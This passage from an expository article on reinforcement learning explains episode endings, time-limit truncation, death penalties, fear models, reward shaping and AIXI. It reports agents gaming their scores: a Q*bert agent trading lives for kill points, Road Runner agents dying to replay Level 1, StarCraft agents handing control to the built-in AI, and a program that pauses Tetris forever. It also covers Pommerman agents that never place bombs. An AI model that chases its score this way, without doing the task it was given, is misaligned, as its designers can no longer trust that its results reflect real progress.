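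The emergency stop in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* is another ending of this kind, which the agent learned to avoid even when it carried no penalty. The paper solves this by keeping the value of the next state in the target, so that a stop lowers the target only by its explicit penalty. This works less well when the ending marks real danger, because the agent never experiences what comes next and has to guess its value. Kobayashi's hanging robot, for example, kept overloading its motors when training ignored the ending.

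### Showing the agent the clock

If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to what the agent observes. They call this agent *time-aware*. It can learn different values for the same state at different times, so the aliasing disappears.

An agent that can see the clock can also learn behaviour that makes sense only near the end of an episode. In one example, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping earns 1 point, but the agent then loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the agent loses any points. If the agent can't see the clock, its best policy is never to jump.

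In another example, a time limit justifies risking death. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit worth 1 point. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. When the car is one slot from the exit with plenty of time left, it should wait, because it will almost certainly get there. With only one step left, it should overtake, because that is more likely to reach the exit in time and a collision earns the same zero as any other failure. Pardo and colleagues found that a time-aware agent trained with PPO adapted its risks to the remaining time, while standard PPO settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

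Pardo and colleagues also compared the two versions of PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each task. At γ = 0.99, standard PPO often kept up with the other version at first and then levelled off, for example on the two-legged Walker2d. They explain that an agent that falls early rarely reaches the time limit, so the conflicting targets become common only once it has learned to stay up. Without discounting, each cutoff leaves out more of the future reward, and standard PPO often failed badly.

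When episodes of Hopper, the one-legged robot, were limited to 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The jump gains some distance but would end in a fall if the simulation continued. This is the best policy for the 300-step task because the fall would come after the last reward that counts, but it would be a bad policy for a robot that has to keep moving.

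*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish really ends the task, it doesn't matter whether the car is about to crash as it crosses the line. If the finish only interrupts the driving, the car should give up some speed to stay safe.

### Bootstrapping through the cutoff

When the designer uses the limit only to vary the agent's experience, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping from the last state the agent reached, as at any other step. The standing robot's target is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 again. The agent doesn't need to observe the remaining time, because the time limit no longer affects its values.

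A small grid shows how the two remedies differ. One corner pays 50 points and the opposite corner pays 20. Each move costs 1 point, staying put is free, and the episode ends after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents with Q-learning:

- The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time. With γ = 0.99, it values a cell three moves from the 50 points at 19.7, whether it has three moves left or one.
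- The time-aware agent heads for the nearest goal if it has time and otherwise stays put.
- The agent that bootstraps through the cutoff always heads for the 50 points, which is right if the clock isn't part of the task.

Bootstrapping through the cutoff also worked on larger tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d in short episodes, then tested them for up to a million steps. The bootstrapping agents did much better than standard PPO on both tasks. One Hopper agent, trained in episodes of only a few hundred steps (the paper gives both 200 and 300), kept hopping for the full million, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests.

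Reda and colleagues found a similar benefit with TD3, which learns action values, as SAC does. They trained simulated walkers with a limit of 1,000 steps and averaged ten runs per setting. Bootstrapping through the cutoff helped most on the four-legged Ant and on HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the others. The gain is surprisingly large, since the one-state calculation gives an error of only 9% at 1,000 steps. An error that varies from state to state may do more harm than a constant error of the same average size.

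Pardo and colleagues also give reasons why programs that ignore these issues often work well enough. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, the observations may contain clues about the time, such as the distance covered, or rewards after the limit may be discounted so heavily that leaving them out matters little.

Another option is to run the episode past its time limit until the rewards still missing are too small to matter, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, 459 extra steps bring the error below 1 point for every step before the limit. This avoids relying on an estimated value, but the extra simulation can take more computation than the original episode.

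### From one signal to two

A program can bootstrap correctly only if it is given the reason the episode ended. For years, the most widely used interface between tasks and learning programs, OpenAI Gym, made this reason easy to miss. After each step, it returned a flag called "done", which was true for both a fall and a timeout. The reason was only in a separate collection of extra information.

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the interface changed. The foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, found that many programs treated "done" the same way in every case, and it blamed missing documentation. In July 2022, it checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network). Only the TensorFlow Agents tutorial handled time limits correctly, and that library had its own interface, which returned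 a discount factor instead of "done".

From version 0.26 of Gym, and in every version of Gymnasium, each step returns two flags. "Terminated" means that the agent has reached a terminal state of the task, and "truncated" means that something outside the task stopped the episode. The correct target uses only the first:

r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′).

The developers considered less disruptive changes, such as a "done" flag that also gave the reason the episode ended, but rejected them because old programs would have kept running while ignoring the new information. Returning five items instead of four makes an old program fail immediately, so its author has to look at the code.

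According to Gymnasium's documentation, reaching a time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, not truncation, and the observation must include the remaining time. Gymnasium has a tool that adds it. But the library's standard time-limit code always reports truncation, so the designer of such a task has to make sure the time limit is reported as termination.

### Code that still gets it wrong

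A training loop has to merge the two flags to know when to restart the task. It is easy to reuse the merged flag in the target, and then having two flags doesn't help. *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm* (Josh00-Lu, February 2024) proposed a correction to CleanRL, a popular collection of learning programs, because its PPO still didn't handle the two cases properly. However, one commenter in a GitHub discussion, *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, says that correct handling doesn't usually make a significant difference to performance.

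The error is hard to notice because the scores can still look normal. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately introduced faults into working training programs. In one test, they reported every time limit as a termination on Pendulum, a task whose rewards are never positive and whose episodes end only at the time limit. In all three runs, the score improved by the required amount and finished within the normal range of ten runs without the fault, so the runs passed both checks of the learning curve. The final network weights differed from those of a correct run with the same seed, so the fault had changed what the agents learned, but not enough to show in the scores.

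That result fits the arithmetic, because a Pendulum agent can't end an episode before the time limit. Three runs on one task don't show that the error is harmless elsewhere, and Reda and colleagues' results suggest it isn't. But the three runs do show that a good learning curve is poor evidence that a program handles time limits correctly.

A program that reads the right flag can still bootstrap from the wrong state. Many simulators restart automatically, so the state they return after a cutoff is the first one of the next episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains legged robots with SAC, therefore stores the state from just before the restart. It also recalculates that state's value at each update, because SAC reuses old experience and a value saved at the cutoff would go out of date. Gou and Lu list a reported fault in SuperSuit, a library for multi-agent tasks, where information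 from the restart overwrote the final observation.

Newer libraries make these mistakes easier to avoid. *Jaxnasium* (2026) returns separate flags and keeps the final observation of each finished episode. It notes that Gymnax, a similar earlier library, has also separated the flags since version 1.0.

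## Penalties for dying and why they can fail

A designer whose agent keeps crashing will usually first try a larger penalty for crashing. In the blocked corridor, where every move costs 0.1 and γ is 0.99, wandering for ever is worth −10, so the penalty at the wall has to be above 9.9 to make crashing worse than wandering. In general, the penalty has to be more than γ/(1 − γ) times the cost per move, which is 99 times the cost at γ = 0.99.

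That calculation assumes the agent is right next to the wall. A penalty k steps away counts only γᵏ times its full size. For a penalty of 100:

| Steps until death | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9 | 90.4 | 99.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 60.5 | 95.1 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 90.5 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 60.6 |

Discounting can make a penalty for dying fail when the fatal choice comes long before the death. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point now but leads to certain death 500 steps later, and nothing else earns points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 counts for only 0.66 at the moment of choice, so the agent takes the shortcut. The penalty would have to be above 152 to prevent this. Discounting hardly matters if the agent can still turn back at the last moment, because at that point the penalty counts in full.

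Discounting also lets an agent increase its return by delaying penalties. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot received a reward at the end of the episode for reaching a target, and penalties along the way that were larger when it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The designers had to add a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

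Clipping rewards can make a penalty for dying ineffective, however large it is. Researchers who train one program on many Atari games commonly clip every reward to between −1 and +1, because scores differ widely between games. Suppose an agent receives −1 on every step and an additional −100 for dying. At γ = 0.99, playing on forever is worth −100 and dying at once is worth −101, so the agent should play on. After clipping, the fatal step gives −1 like any other step, and dying at once is better by 99 points. Raising the penalty to 5,000 would not help, because the fatal step would still be clipped to −1. Dividing every reward by 101 instead would also bring the rewards into that range, but without changing which policy is best.

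### When it is better to do nothing

Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1 point, standing still is worth 0, and an attempt carries a 5% risk of death. With a death penalty of P, an attempt is worth 0.95 − 0.05P on average, which is negative when P is above 19. An agent with a penalty of 20 should therefore never try. For a risk r, the penalty above which the agent should never try is (1 − r)/r, which is 99 at a risk of 1%, 4 at 20% and 1 at 50%.

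Beginners die more often than experts, so a penalty that suits a trained agent may stop an untrained one from trying. With a penalty of 10, an attempt is worth 0.45 points at a 5% risk of death but −1.2 at a 20% risk. Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose an agent with the 5% risk judges attempts by their average result so far and stops when the average drops below zero. About 40% of such agents will die within their first ten attempts, and a death that early is enough to stop an agent for good, because it learns nothing new by standing still.

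Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Imagined Potential Games*, ran into both failures in one task. They trained an agent to get through a hallway too narrow for two, with other agents coming towards it. When the collision penalty was too high, the agent kept so far from obstacles that it never entered the hallway. When the penalty was too low, the agent collided and so escaped its accumulating negative rewards. Those negative rewards could be large because the agent had to back away from the goal to let another pass. Sun and colleagues solved this by giving the agent a reward of at least 0.01 for every step it stayed alive. They report this as practical experience and don't give the penalty sizes, so it's hard to say how wide the workable range was.

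The most studied overcautious agents play Pommerman, a version of the console game *Bomberman* made for testing learning programs. A player can kill opponents and clear wooden walls only with bombs, which explode after ten steps and kill anyone in range, including the player who placed them. The only reward comes at the end of the game. *Pommerman* (2018), by the game's designers, notes that placing bombs correlates strongly with losing but is necessary for winning. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, by Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), reports that learning agents commonly settle on never placing bombs.

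Hiding instead of placing bombs is a reasonable choice for a beginner. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates that an agent moving at random on a typical starting board has a 38–46% chance of dying from its own bomb, depending on the corner it starts in. If the chance is 40% per bomb, an agent that needs two bombs to win survives both only 36% of the time. By the formula above, hiding is then the better choice if the penalty for dying is over 0.56, and the actual penalty is 1. Hiding can even win, because opponents often blow themselves up. In *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019), an agent trained with DQN stopped placing bombs and looked for a corner to hide in, but the evidence comes from only about five games, all of which it lost.

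Kartal and colleagues kept the penalty unchanged and tried to make exploration less deadly. Several copies of their agent played in parallel, and some chose moves with a planner that simulated about 100 continuations at a time. The network learned both to win and to imitate the planner. On a small two-player board, it learned faster and reached a better policy than it did without the planner.

Other designers reward movement. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a car-like robot 500 points for escaping a narrow dead end and −500 for crashing, plus a small reward for speed to discourage freezing. A robot that drives back and forth without leaving also collects the speed reward, so the reward for escaping has to outweigh it.

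A collision penalty can work well when a collision doesn't end the episode. In *The One RING* (2024), which trained a single program to steer many kinds of indoor robot, collisions mainly wasted time, and adding a penalty of 0.1 lowered the collision rate from 7.8% to 4.0%. Hao had less success with the robot arm and its two pillars. Raising the penalty for passing through a pillar from 0.2 to 10 per step reduced collisions from 6.5% to 1.0% of episodes. But when the pillars were almost twice as thick as in training, the arm reached its target safely only 18% of the time, compared with 89% for an arm trained with the 0.2 penalty plus another for coming close. When only contact is penalized, passing close to a pillar scores no worse than staying far from it.

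### Forgetting where the edge is

A penalty can also stop working because the agent has become good at avoiding it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus some random noise. Each turn, the player earns points equal to its position, but it dies if it falls off either end.

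No reward in this game is negative, so a player never gains by dying. Walking from the middle straight off the top earns about 38 points in 50 steps, whereas a player who stops at 0.9 earns 90 points every 100 steps for as long as the game lasts. A DQN agent quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it switched to always moving right and began falling again.

The cycle works roughly like this:

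1. The agent falls several times. The falls go into its memory of past steps, and it learns to turn back near the edge.
2. It stops falling, and newer steps gradually push the old falls out of memory.
3. The steps that remain show only that higher positions earn more. Nothing stops the network from extending that trend past the edge.
4. The agent moves right, falls, and has to learn about the edge again.

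A table-based agent doesn't have this problem, because updating one entry leaves the others alone. Lipton and colleagues point out that a larger penalty doesn't help a DQN, because the penalty disappears from memory along with the falls. Keeping every step doesn't help either, because falls become rare among the stored steps. If there are 100 falls among a million stored steps, and each update uses 32 steps chosen at random, only about one update in 300 includes a fall. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often, but this didn't improve on the ordinary DQN.

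Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the *fear radius*. When the agent dies, the program stores the last few states in a danger memory and the earlier ones in a safe memory. It never discards the danger states, and it draws half the fear model's training examples from each memory, so danger states stay at 50% however rare deaths become. The agent's new target is

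usual target − λF(s′),

where λ is the *fear factor*. On a fatal step the program subtracts the whole of λ. Because it subtracts this from the target, clipping the rewards wouldn't shrink it.

On Adventure Seeker, with a fear factor of 40 and a radius of 5 steps, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. On CartPole, where an ordinary DQN never stopped dropping the pole, a short radius gave mixed results. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only for the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. When Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead, agents with a fear model did far better than those without.

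They also tested three Atari games, with a fear factor of 0.5 and a radius of 5, and counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear model raised scores and reduced deaths. In Seaquest, scores rose but deaths didn't fall, perhaps because accepting some deaths earned more points than avoiding them. The improvement was largest in Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road. The ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly. Forgetting can't explain that difference, because an agent that has never scored has no good policy to forget. The fear term probably helped by giving the agent feedback long before its first successful crossing.

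Lipton and colleagues don't report results for a DQN that received the same penalty at death but had no fear model. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the earlier warnings.

Subtracting fear changes the task, so an agent could learn the wrong policy even with a perfect fear model. The first of two theorems bounds the resulting loss, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an optimal policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The best policy for the altered task then earns at most λε less per step in the original task. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most a negligible 0.005 points per step. With λ = 40, the limit rises to 0.4, and once ε reaches 2.5% it equals the largest possible reward, so the theorem gives no useful bound. In Adventure Seeker, the best policy may well spend that much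 time in danger, because the highest rewards are right next to the edge.

In the second theorem, the fear model is trained on N examples, and the loss from its mistakes shrinks in proportion to 1/N and grows with λ and with the model's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible it is. Planning with a smaller discount factor adds a further loss that more examples don't reduce. The proof contains a factor of 3,200, so a model with a VC dimension of 1,000 would need over three million examples before the bound on its error rate fell below 100%. Both theorems are about best policies and don't guarantee that a DQN will find one or retain it.

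### Deaths that are already certain

The short fear radius failed on CartPole because the warning came too late for the agent to recover. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) call a state a *dead end* if every possible course of action from it eventually leads to a bad ending. An agent can spend a long time in dead ends before it dies, and the longer it does, the more discounting reduces the penalty for entering them.

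Exploration is especially slow if there are many dead ends and the rewards are far away, which Fatemi and colleagues call the *bridge effect*. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of stepping off a bridge at each of 100 steps gets across only 0.6% of the time. Their method learns a second value function that measures only danger and uses it to limit how often the agent explores dangerous actions.

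*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) shows how a value function can keep the penalty for death from shrinking with distance. The function gives −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The value of a state is then minus the probability of dying from there even with the best possible choices, so a dead end is worth −1 whether death is one step away or 500. A second function gives +1 for survival, and the method flags a state as a likely dead end if both values are low enough. In a small grid example, the method still missed some dead ends because training stopped before the values were accurate.

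Dead-end methods can be overcautious too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) criticises an earlier method for measuring danger by what happens under the agent's current policy. A clumsy agent often dies where a skilled one wouldn't, so the earlier method treats some safe states as dead ends. The newer method measures the danger that would remain if the agent did everything it could to escape.

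### Extra rewards that cancel out

Terminal penalties and fear terms can both change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of change preserves the best policy in every task.

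The additions are harmless because they cancel. In an episode that goes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The starting score, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does. In an endless task, the other term shrinks to nothing. But if the episode ends after N steps, γᴺ times the score of the final state is left over, and it depends on where and when the agent finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings, both one step from a state with a score of zero. With γ = 0.99, the final step is worth:

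- ending A (reward 0, score 1,000): 0 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- ending B (reward 100, score 10): 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 109.9

The agent should choose B but learns to choose A. If A is a pit, the agent learns to jump in because of the shaping. Setting both final scores to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

With discounting, giving every ending the same nonzero score isn't enough. If the score is 100, finishing after 5 steps adds 95 points and finishing after 100 steps adds only 37, so the agent gains by dying early. Leaving out the extra reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, isn't enough either, because nothing then cancels the score of the second-to-last state.

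Grześ applies the same rule to time limits, so the final score Φ must be zero even when the episode is cut off. This is right if the agent values everything after the cutoff at zero, but an agent that bootstraps through the cutoff should keep the score. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly Φ, so the agent's estimate for the next state already offsets the score.

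*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule by keeping nonzero scores at terminal states, because they have a stronger effect on learning speed. It relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy.

A designer might use shaping to warn an agent away from a pit, say by assigning a score of −10 beside the pit and 0 everywhere else. The agent then loses 9.9 points when it steps up to the edge. If it steps back on the next move, it gains 10 points, which are worth 9.9 after discounting. If it falls in, it gains the same 10 points, because the pit's score has to be zero. The warning may change what the agent tries first, but it adds nothing to the total penalty for dying. If crashing is the best policy under the original rewards, as in the open corridor at 0.11 per move, it is still the best policy after correct shaping.

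## Games in which losing a life earns points

Penalties and shaping both assume that death stops the rewards. In many video games it doesn't. The player has several lives, and after losing one, the character reappears and the game continues. Dying is then a move like any other, and its value is

r + γⁿV(s′),

where r is the reward that the death itself brings, s′ is the state in which the character reappears, and n is the number of steps until it does. Honda and colleagues used the same sum for their model car, which lost time and points in a crash because it resumed driving close to the wall it had hit. A game character can reappear somewhere better than the place where it died, or score points by dying. An agent can then gain by dying even if no reward is ever negative, and the zero-value convention matters only on the last life.

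### A loop of deaths in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of platforms and changes their colour as it lands, while enemies chase it. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the level. It let an enemy come close and jumped off the platform. The enemy jumped after it and died too. The agent lost a life, but the kill brought enough points to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating this.

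If each kill brings enough points to earn a life, the agent can repeat the loop until the episode reaches its time limit, which here was 25,000 steps. If it took two kills to earn a life, an agent with four lives could jump only about seven times before the game ended.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their agents with an *evolution strategy*, a simple method from the 1970s that repeats three steps:

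1. Make 798 copies of a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, and add different random noise to each copy.
2. Let each copy play one episode and record its score.
3. Average the 50 best copies, with more weight on the better ones, and start again from the result.

This method has no discount factor and no value estimates, so a wrong value for a terminal state can't explain the jumps. A death affects training only through the episode's total score, and in this loop each death raised that score.

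Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs per game, each on 400 processors for ten hours, and tested each final network in 30 games. On Q*bert, the three runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The highest average fits a second solution, so it almost certainly has nothing to do with dying. In this solution, the agent finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to almost a million before time ran out. This bug appeared in only 8 of the 30 test games, and the other 22 scores were a few thousand each, which gives an average of about 263,000.

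Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no score for the loop of deaths. If it came from their second-best run, its 16,673 points were unremarkable. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that A3C, a policy-gradient method, averaged 15,008 and 19,176 points on Q*bert under two settings of the simulator. If the game keeps awarding lives for points, an ordinary player who scores enough in each life never runs out of lives either, so the loop is the best policy only if it earns more points per minute than finishing levels does. It may have been just a good enough strategy that the search couldn't escape, since Chrabaszcz and colleagues often saw their runs stay on a plateau for long periods.

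Agents trained in the same way also died early in Seaquest, but for a different reason. In most runs, the agent steered its submarine to the bottom of the sea, shot left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. It never learned to react to the falling oxygen supply, and the death earned it no points.

### When a lost life ends the episode

Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. Other researchers count each life as a separate episode, as in the 2015 DQN experiments. Each lost life is then a terminal state, so the agent values everything after it at zero.

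That rule would have hidden the loop in Q*bert. The first jump would have earned the points for one kill at most and ended the episode. The extra life would have been worthless, because the agent could only use it in a later episode. An agent that stayed on the platforms and kept scoring would have done better.

Counting each life as an episode does no harm if the lives are independent. Suppose a player has three lives, each worth an expected 100 points. Losing one before scoring any points reduces the expected total from 300 to 200. If each life is an episode, the same death reduces the value from 100 to 0. The loss is 100 points either way, so the agent should take the same risks. But if something carries over from one life to the next, such as a door that stays open, a level already reached or a bonus life, the agent is too careful because it ignores what it would still have after dying.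 It also can't learn that an extra life is worth having.

Bellemare and colleagues found that the rule raised scores in some games but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms full of traps. They point out that losing a life there is very different from starting a new episode. The text of their paper gives their agent's average score as 1,127 points without the rule and 142.5 with it, but a table appears to give 142.5 as the average without the rule, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They call the observation anecdotal.

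In simulated robotics, too, a walking robot's episode usually ends early if its torso drops below a set height. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes what happened when Batra and colleagues removed this rule. They were looking for as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by how long each foot touched the ground. A gait in which neither foot touched the ground seemed impossible. Without the rule, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. An agent trained with the usual rule can't discover this gait, because its episode ends when it falls.

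### Dying to replay an easy level

In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird runs away from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment that makes them repeat part of Level 1. They earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

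Saunders and colleagues cite Bellemare and colleagues for this exploit, but the earlier paper doesn't describe the deaths. It sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore and lists Road Runner among eight with a "score exploit", meaning that an agent with simple random exploration finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. Bellemare and colleagues call such behaviour optimal by score, the measure researchers use, whereas Saunders and colleagues call the deaths in Road Runner a local optimum, which implies that a better policy exists.

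Both can be right, depending on how well the agent plays Level 2. Suppose the agent has three lives, the repeatable part of Level 1 is worth 1,000 points, and the agent earns X points per life on Level 2. Ignore discounting. The totals are then:

- go straight on to Level 2: 1,000 + 3X
- die twice on Level 1 first: 3,000 + X

Dying on Level 1 is better if the agent earns fewer than 1,000 points per life on Level 2. A beginner who earns 200 points per life there scores 1,600 by going straight on and 3,200 by dying first. An expert who earns 5,000 points per life scores 16,000 by going straight on and 8,000 by dying first. As with the wolf, dying early also gives the agent less practice, because it reaches Level 2 with one life instead of three.

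A penalty for each lost life wouldn't help in this example, because both agents eventually lose all three lives and the penalty lowers their totals by the same amount. To work, the penalty would have to apply only to deaths on Level 1. Treating each life as a separate episode would also remove the exploit, because the agent would no longer count the points from replaying Level 1.

An agent can similarly profit by giving up control without dying. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Jakob Foerster of early experiments in which agents commanded small armies in StarCraft II. Scores rose because the agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently. The researchers had thought the agents were learning to fight. In the formula for the value of dying, V(s′) would here be the value of letting a better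 player finish the game. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

### Death as a shortcut

The same incentive can arise without reinforcement learning. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents a program that plays Nintendo games by searching through possible button presses. Murphy wrote the paper for a humorous computer science conference, but the program is real.

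The program starts from a short recording of a person playing. It finds which numbers in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory tend to go up during the recording, such as the score or the position in the level, and treats further increases as progress. To play, it keeps about 40 possible sequences of future inputs, each between 50 and 800 frames long (at most 13 seconds). It tries them in an emulator, commits to the ten frames that seem to lead to the most progress, and repeats.

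The program has no separate rule about death. When Mario falls into a pit, little changes in memory until the game returns him to a checkpoint. The program can avoid the pit only if its continuations are long enough to include that reset, and even then it counts only the progress lost. After finishing World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros., Mario jumped straight into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy suggests three reasons: the reset undid only one screen of progress, the number of lives wasn't among the values the program used to measure progress, and the other continuations were probably making little progress.

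In Bubble Bobble, the program controlled Bub, a small dinosaur who traps monsters in bubbles, and lost his first lives quickly. Murphy explains that when a character reappears soon after dying, the program can use death as a fast way to get to the corner where the character reappears. On Bub's last life, the program began to play carefully. Its measure of progress had not changed, but the next death would end the game instead of returning Bub to the corner. The change in play is consistent with the program responding to what came after each death, although the evidence is a single recorded game.

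### Pausing before the end

On that last life, the program also began to pause the game. It could do this because the person in the recording had pressed Start to get through the menus, and the same button pauses play. When every continuation looked bad, the program paused for about a thousand frames, generating new continuations until one looked good. Then it resumed play and killed three monsters in quick succession.

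The program played Tetris terribly, perhaps because placing a piece earns a few points immediately and it had no reason to fit the pieces together. It didn't complete a single line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed.

Murphy's program did better by pausing Tetris forever, because it would lose when the game ended. The wolf in the boulder example had the opposite incentive to end its game early, because it lost points for as long as the game continued. A permanently paused game works like an absorbing state. Murphy's program probably even counted the pause as slight progress, because some of the numbers it tracked, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

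A penalty for each time step would stop a reinforcement learning agent from pausing for ever, but it could also bring back the wolf's problem. As in the blocked corridor, an agent that plays badly should then get more reward by losing as quickly as possible, unless the penalty for losing is large enough.

### Novelty rewards after game over

Some designers reward an agent for reaching situations it hasn't seen before, because points are too rare to guide it. Bellemare and colleagues estimated how familiar each Atari screen was and gave the agent a bonus that shrank as it saw similar screens more often. In Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent trained with the bonus had visited 15 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with two for an agent trained without it.

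A novelty reward is never negative, so if it stops at game over, it works like a survival bonus. An agent may then stay with any safe source of novelty it finds. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red. The program stored earlier screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen didn't closely match any of them. The agent left the starting room quickly but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing screens that counted as new. It had found a reward it could collect for as long as the episode lasted, although it wasn't avoiding death. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens.

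There is a good argument for letting novelty rewards continue to count after game over. A new game resets the score but not the agent's record of what it has seen. An unexplored room will be just as new in the next game, so an agent that dies mainly loses the time it takes to get back through familiar rooms.

Suppose an agent stands at a chasm. A jump succeeds 10% of the time and leads to new rooms worth 50 points of novelty, and a failed jump means game over. Staying on the near side is worth 10 points. If nothing counts after game over, jumping is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, so the agent should stay. Now let novelty keep counting, and suppose it takes 30 steps to return to the chasm. With γ = 0.99, the value V of jumping in every game until a jump succeeds is

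V = 5 + 0.9 × 0.99³⁰ × V,

which gives about 15 points, so the agent should jump.

This doesn't usually make death attractive in itself, because the start of the game is the part most familiar to the agent. But once the agent has seen everything within reach, death can become attractive if starting a new game is the quickest way to an unexplored area, as it was for Bub.

Game points need different treatment because an agent can earn the same points again in every new game. If points earned after game over also counted, the agent could collect a prize near the start, die and collect it again. This would be the Road Runner exploit with unlimited lives. At γ = 0.99, a 10-point prize collected now and every 20 steps after that is worth about 55 points, and the agent never has to play the rest of the game.

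A designer can give the agent separate value estimates for novelty and points, so that future novelty still counts after a lost life but future points do not. Bellemare and colleagues' version of A3C adds the novelty bonus to the game's points before the agent learns from either, so both have to stop counting at the same moment. This may be one reason why treating each life as an episode seemed to hurt in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent's estimates left out the novelty it could still find in unexplored rooms after losing a life.

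## An idealised agent that seeks or avoids death by the sign of its rewards

In many of the cases so far, it was hard to separate what the rewards favoured from what the agent had learned. Martin and colleagues avoid this problem by studying agents that exist only as mathematical definitions. Such an agent always takes the action with the highest expected return according to its own predictions, so poor play can't explain its death.

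The best known of these agents is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, one of the three authors, defined in 2000. AIXI knows nothing about its task at the start. It has a list of every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and it gives simpler programs more weight. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. On each step, AIXI does three things:

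1. It shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the latest observation and reward well.
2. It averages the programs' predictions, according to their weights.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected return under that average.

No computer can carry out these steps exactly. Researchers use AIXI to prove what an ideal learner would do.

### Predictions that add up to less than one

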